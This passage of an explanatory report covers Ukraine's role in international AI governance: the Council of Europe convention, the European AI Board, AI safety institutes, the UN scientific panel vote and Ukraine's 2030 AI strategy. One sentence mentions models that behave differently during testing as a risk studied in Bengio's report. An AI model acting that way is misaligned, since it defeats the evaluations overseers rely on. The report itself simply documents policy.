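The convention would require more of Ukraine than the summit declarations do. According to the Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025), the state must respect human dignity, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination when it makes laws and uses AI in the public sector, and the systems must be reliable and safe. Bornyakov linked these principles to plans to add AI to Diia, the government services app, and Mriia, an app for schools.

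The convention would affect companies indirectly. The ministry planned to offer them HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing and reducing the risks an AI system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention would not apply to Ukraine's military AI because it excludes defence.

Ukraine takes on these duties only when its parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, ratifies the convention. In its explanatory note to the June 2026 strategy, the Ministry of Digital Transformation still described ratification as a future step. The strategy lists the convention among the frameworks Ukraine has already adopted, which overstates the convention's legal status in Ukraine.

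Cooperation with the Council of Europe is nevertheless set to grow. Its Committee of Ministers has approved an action plan for Ukraine for 2027–2030, and Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced that AI is an official priority of the plan for the first time.

### The European AI Board

The European AI Board brings together representatives of EU countries to coordinate how they apply the AI Act. Ukraine asked to take part in March 2025, and the European Commission made it an observer. The AI team of Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation attended its first high-level meeting on 24 October. The ministry's *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025) makes observer status sound like full membership, but only EU countries can vote.

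The Ukrainian team reported on the White Paper and on plans to adopt the AI Act. It asked for help with its regulatory sandbox and with building regulatory institutions, and said Ukraine wanted to join EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership.

Observer status is most useful as a source of information. At the October meeting, EU countries discussed how to adapt the AI Act to national conditions and whether to simplify the rules. Ukraine has to write a law that matches the Act while the Act is still changing, and as an observer on the board it can hear about changes early.

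### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is separate from the report's panel, though both grew out of the AI summits and the UK's institute is involved in both. The network consists of government bodies that test AI models, compare their methods and carry out joint tests, while panel members comment on drafts of a scientific review.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science that ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul. Ukraine signed only the separate Ministerial Statement. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and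 Science.

Ukraine was not a founding member, and its government has announced no institute of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the WINWIN AI Centre of Excellence, named after Ukraine's innovation strategy, but its main task is to identify good AI products and bring them into government. A new institute looks unlikely because the government, in its draft AI strategy, rules out creating parallel institutions for AI. It plans to extend the powers of existing ones instead, which it expects to be cheaper and less bureaucratic.

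Ukraine therefore depends on foreign institutes, independent researchers and developers to find out what the most capable models can do. The panel seat helps a little, because Bengio's report summarises tests of these models and Molchanovskyi can read the drafts.

### The vote on the UN scientific panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The Assembly established the panel in 2025 to publish an annual assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects.

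The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, as it did for another UN body at the same meeting, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments to the panel. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said the organisation should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

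Ukraine's concern was the expert Russia had nominated, which was unrelated to the American reasons. Its representative supported the panel but expressed "serious reservations" about this expert. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), he said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN's account does not name the expert, but the panel's Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, who works at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

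The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject Neznamov alone. Voting in favour would have meant approving his appointment, while voting against would have meant joining the United States in opposing a panel that Ukraine wanted. Ukraine also joined a statement by Cyprus, on behalf of the EU and other countries, that welcomed the panel and called on its members to protect its independence.

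The argument about Neznamov is over whether an expert who works for a state-owned company can serve in a personal capacity. Ukraine's concern is reasonable because the panel's influence depends on trust, especially as Russia is waging war on Ukraine and has an interest in how the world judges military and surveillance technology. But Neznamov is one of 40 members, and many scientists depend on governments for their salaries or research money. As a more general safeguard, the United Kingdom's representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

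Ukraine has had no such difficulty with the International AI Safety Report. It has kept its seat on the advisory panel throughout, and Russia has no seat. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the abstention was hardly a judgement on his leadership. No country is guaranteed a place among the UN panel's 40 experts, whereas the governments behind the report each have a seat on its advisory panel.

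### Safety in the AI strategy to 2030

Ukraine's domestic plans give some idea of how it might use these international connections. The government published a first draft of its AI strategy on 30 March 2026, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *The Path to AI Development by 2030* (2026) set the goal for Ukraine to be one of the world's top three countries in AI adoption. A revised draft followed in June. According to the ministry, only one organisation, the telecoms association TELAS, commented on it during the two-week consultation. dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations* reported that the Cabinet was preparing to approve the strategy and its operational plan, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

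The Ukrainian government's approach is to manage AI's risks rather than avoid them. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (first draft, English version) argues that too much caution could limit the benefits of AI. It treats slow adoption as a serious danger in itself, because Ukraine could fall behind economically during reconstruction and lose some of its ability to defend itself.

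This argument is strongest for ordinary business software, since only 4.6% of Ukrainian enterprises reported using AI in 2025. It is weaker for the dangers Bengio's report focuses on, such as help with biological weapons or models that behave differently during testing. Slowing adoption in Ukraine would do little to reduce those dangers, and speeding it up wouldn't help the country prepare for them. The June draft, the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, covers opaque systems, biased data, discrimination, mistaken automated decisions and cyber threats. Of these, cyber threats overlap most with the current scope of Bengio's report.

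The war also affects Ukraine's priorities. The strategy puts defence first, and the government wants to help set international standards for responsible military AI. The Council of Europe convention excludes this subject, and Bengio's report largely leaves it out.

The draft operational plan, the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026), gives each measure a deadline. These are the ones closest to AI safety and testing:

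| Deadline | Measure |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Classify training datasets by sensitivity and require a security assessment before state AI projects begin |
| December 2026 | List the types of AI system that must be able to work offline, with procedures for checking them |
| December 2026 | Submit a draft AI law to the Cabinet |
| December 2027 | Offer developers a voluntary HUDERIA assessment on the ministry's website |
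| December 2027 | Develop a cybersecurity standard for AI systems |
| December 2027 | Create a working group on the ethics and law of military AI, and train commanders and operators |
| June 2028 | Put the regulatory sandbox on a permanent footing, with at least 200 projects tested |
| June 2028 | Submit a bill for a single digital regulator that would supervise the AI market |
| December 2028 | Approve a system for classifying AI by risk, with separate provisions for defence and security |
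| December 2028 | Adopt at least ten national standards on AI quality management and risk assessment that match European ones |

The sandbox is the part of the plan closest to the work of an AI safety institute, but it is for companies to test their own products. The plan does not provide for government tests of dangerous abilities in leading general-purpose models.

The first draft of the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028 of the Strategy* seemed more ambitious. It included a "national AI safety system", due in December 2028, which is missing from the June version. The system would have consisted of security requirements for AI infrastructure and a method for quantifying risks based on FAIR, a model that companies use to calculate likely losses from security failures. The word "safety" in the title probably comes from *bezpeka*,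 which also means "security", since the content was about protecting computer systems. The June draft has the cybersecurity standard in its place, so Ukraine lost less than the title suggests.

Delays to other measures may matter more. Between the two drafts, the deadlines for the regulator bill and the ten standards each moved a year later, to June 2028 and December 2028 respectively. The government acknowledges in the strategy that without national standards nobody can certify high-risk AI systems in Ukraine. If the draft law passes quickly, it could take effect before there is a regulator to enforce it or a way to certify the products it covers.

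International cooperation in the plan is mostly about defence, research and trade:

- By December 2027, Ukrainian experts should join a subgroup of the European Research Area Forum, which deals with research policy.
- By December 2028, the defence ministry should connect its planned Defence AI Factory, a platform for coordinating military AI development, with EU and NATO programmes.
- By the same date, several ministries should be monitoring partners' export controls so that Ukraine can keep buying AI hardware and software.

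None of the plan's measures mentions the International AI Safety Report, the network of institutes or the UN scientific panel. The plan makes no ministry responsible for supporting Molchanovskyi's work on the report or acting on its findings.

The plan also includes no new funding. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation stated in the explanatory note that the responsible bodies would pay for the measures from their existing budgets, foreign aid and EU programmes. During a war, it may be hard to secure those funds for voluntary assessments and technical standards.
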